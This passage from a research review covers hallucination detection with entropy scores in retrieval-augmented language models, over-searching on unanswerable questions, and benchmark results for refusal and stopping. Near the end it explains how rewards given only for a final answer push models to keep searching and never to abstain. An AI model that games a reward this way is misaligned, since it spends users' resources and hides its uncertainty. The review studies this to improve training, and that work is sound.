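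The remedy multiplies entropy by a factor that is small when the induction heads are copying and large when they are idle, which tends to mean attending to an uninformative token such as a bracket. For example, with made-up factors of 0.2 and 0.8, an entropy of 2.0 would become 0.4 for a copied answer and 1.6 for an answer written without copying. The table gives the range of AUROC for detecting hallucinations across three to six open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. The INTRYGUE ranges use average values on CoQA and extreme values on the other datasets.

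| Test set | Typical length (words) | Average entropy | INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a text | 2–5 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.82 |
| XSum, short summaries | 33–55 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.62–0.73 |
| MS MARCO, long answers | 93–168 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CNN/DM, news summaries | 77–90 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.60–0.69 |

Plain entropy worked fairly well on answers of a few words, so retrieved text does not always make it useless. The correction helped most on long answers but made results worse on yes-or-no questions, where the model has to reason and has nothing to copy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correction wrongly flagged 43% of correct yes-or-no answers, compared with 31% for average entropy.

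Even a perfect version of this score would measure only agreement with the documents. If the first search returned a false passage and the model copied it, the score would be low, and a trigger based on the score would not start another search.

### A conflicting result

Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, found a much stronger relationship. Their program drafts an answer from retrieved passages and keeps it if entropy is low. Otherwise, it discards the draft and gives the full documents to a long-context model. In 2,000 answers about financial filings, the correlation between entropy and hallucination was 0.85. Of the answers with entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded, while 72% of those with entropy above 1.8 were hallucinated.

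The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. The researchers included misleading passages designed to produce high entropy, so their test set often pairs bad evidence with high entropy. Of 100 high-entropy failures they inspected, 67 came from a top passage that was on topic but factually wrong. Kuleshova and colleagues mostly studied a different error, in which the model strays from a document it should have followed.

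The two groups also combined token entropies differently. Olufadewa and colleagues averaged them over the first 30 tokens, while the overlap reported in *INTRYGUE* is in the highest value from the whole response. A harmless word is more likely to set the maximum in a long response, as with FLARE's lowest token probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over the whole response also worked poorly on long text.

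Labels are the least clear part of the comparison. *INTRYGUE* labelled each response as hallucinated or not, using existing annotations for two test sets and GPT-4o's judgments for the other two. Olufadewa and colleagues say little about how they labelled theirs. If they used yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.85 would mean that entropy separated hallucinated from grounded answers almost completely. The correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99 if half of the answers were hallucinated and entropy followed a bell curve of the same width in each group. That is hard to reconcile with 28% of the highest-entropy answers being grounded. The correlation may therefore use graded labels, and so not be directly comparable with the AUROC figures.

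The routing results raise a similar question. On LongBench v2, a test with very long documents, the system scored 56.9%, against 41.2% for retrieval alone and 58.4% for always reading everything. It reportedly sent only 18.2% of questions to the long-context model across its tests. At that rate, the 15.7-point gain over retrieval alone would require a net 86% of those questions to change from wrong to right, but the long-context model answers only 58.4% correctly overall. The 18.2% may leave out questions that an initial classifier sent straight to the long-context model, or the system's own retrieval may have been better than the baseline's.

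### Searching for answers that don't exist

A model that can search repeatedly may keep searching even when a question can't be answered. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tests this with 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not, matched for length and subject. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has a false premise, while its answerable counterpart asks how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Other unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup, or leave out context, such as which Georgia the user means.

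The main comparison covers nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses and agreed with human graders 84% of the time.

Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The nine separate scores without search average 53.6%, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

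More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Average abstention among the other eight fell from 52.7% without search to 50.2% with it, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by almost 13 points. All nine did worst on questions with missing context, where average abstention was only 27.7% even without search.

To measure cost, the researchers define tokens per correctness:

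TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. Abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. A response with 200 written tokens, 1,000 read tokens and one search comes to 200 + 250 + 500 = 950. If half of such responses are correct, TPC is 1,900.

Search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765. Because each search counts for 500 and about 58% of responses were correct, an average of 765 allows less than one search per question. By the same calculation, only o4-mini and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B could have averaged clearly more than one. Long runs of pointless searches must therefore have been uncommon in the main test, though they may still account for much of the TPC.

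Further experiments varied one condition at a time:

- **Search limit.** With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven. Abstention kept getting worse as the limit rose to 19.
- **Reasoning effort.** Moving o4-mini from low to high effort nearly tripled TPC, from 517 to 1,492. It raised accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered abstention by 1.2, which is about three and seven questions.
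- **Noisy results.** Six models searched a web collection with Wikipedia removed. Their TPC was 3.6 times as high as with Wikipedia, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and abstention hardly changed.
- **Conversation length.** GPT-4o-mini became worse at abstaining after several answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after several unanswerable ones. TPC rose with length in both cases.

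Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. The models correctly abstained about 90% of the time or more when all of the relevant evidence suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when none of it did. The questions in the two cases were different, so the evidence may not have caused the whole difference.

The researchers tried four remedies on six models:

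| Remedy | Answerable (% right) | Unanswerable (% abstained) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Add documents that say the question has no answer | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

Adding one instruction improved abstention by ten points, four times as much as search had worsened it in the eight larger or steadier models. Much of the failure to abstain therefore seems to come from models assuming that the user wants an answer. All four remedies made answers to ordinary questions slightly less accurate.

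### Newer models

In *HopRefusalBench*, the closest repeat on 2026 models, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 889 multi-hop questions, each with one unanswerable step, and let ten models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | False answer, no search | False answer, search | Used all searches without answering |
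|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 72.0 | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| Average of all ten | 33.1 | 23.0 | 60.6 | 43.8 | 31.2 |

Search reduced correct refusals in nine of the ten models, so the problem persists, but it also reduced false answers in eight of them. Correct refusals fell mainly because models used up their searches and returned nothing. The researchers did not then ask for a final answer, and some of those models might have refused correctly if asked.

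Models did better when the unanswerable step came last. Qwen3.5-397B refused correctly on 55% of those questions, but on only about 30% when that step came earlier and the rest of the question gave it something plausible to pursue. Even after finding enough evidence to refuse, models kept searching in 12% to 58% of cases. The test contains no answerable questions, so it can't show how much searching helps when an answer exists. Xie and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which leaves open how much long reasoning would change the results.

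Some recent models are good at deciding when to search on clear-cut questions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the questions they could answer from memory and on 90% to 92% of those they could not.

### Learning when to stop

A model may judge its search results useless and still not stop searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models HotpotQA questions and a search tool that the researchers could set to return paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked about each of these results separately, the models called 97% to 100% of them useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models compared stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

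Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the program forced it to answer, it was right on 114. The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not obviously a mistake. But telling smaller models about the limit mostly led them to delay answering until they reached it. When the researchers doubled the limit, those models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and gained nothing.

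Turning on the reasoning mode did not solve the problem either. When the tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning on, up from 11% with it off. But when the tool failed only twice and then recovered, the model still answered before receiving any real result on 47% of questions.

A rule enforced outside the model did work. After the model had judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to give a final answer. Averaged over six test conditions, including one with no tool failures, this raised Haiku's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. The limit of five suited these tests, where a failing tool either recovered after at most three results or never recovered. A real search engine would need its own limit.

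Training may contribute to the habit. Many developers train search models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. A right answer then gets the same reward after ten searches as after one, so the model has an incentive to search whenever there is even a tiny chance it will help. If every training question has an answer, abstaining is never rewarded. Search-R1 was trained with this kind of reward, and when its search tool was broken, it searched until it reached its limit on 45% of questions. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since models without such training often did the same. *SAAS* (2026) aims to remove the incentive by penalizing searches on questions the model can answer from memory, as well as searches beyond the minimum needed. With Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the rate of needless searching on questions answerable from memory to 45.9%, compared with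 99.9% and 100% for two other trained systems.

Other developers instead reward models for searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus for additional tool calls, up to 30, if the final answer earns some credit, because finding a document may take many differently worded queries. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) penalizes repeated searches but gives no final reward for an answer without any retrieved evidence, even if the answer is correct. A model trained that way learns to search even when it could answer correctly without searching, so its decision to search no longer indicates that it is unsure.
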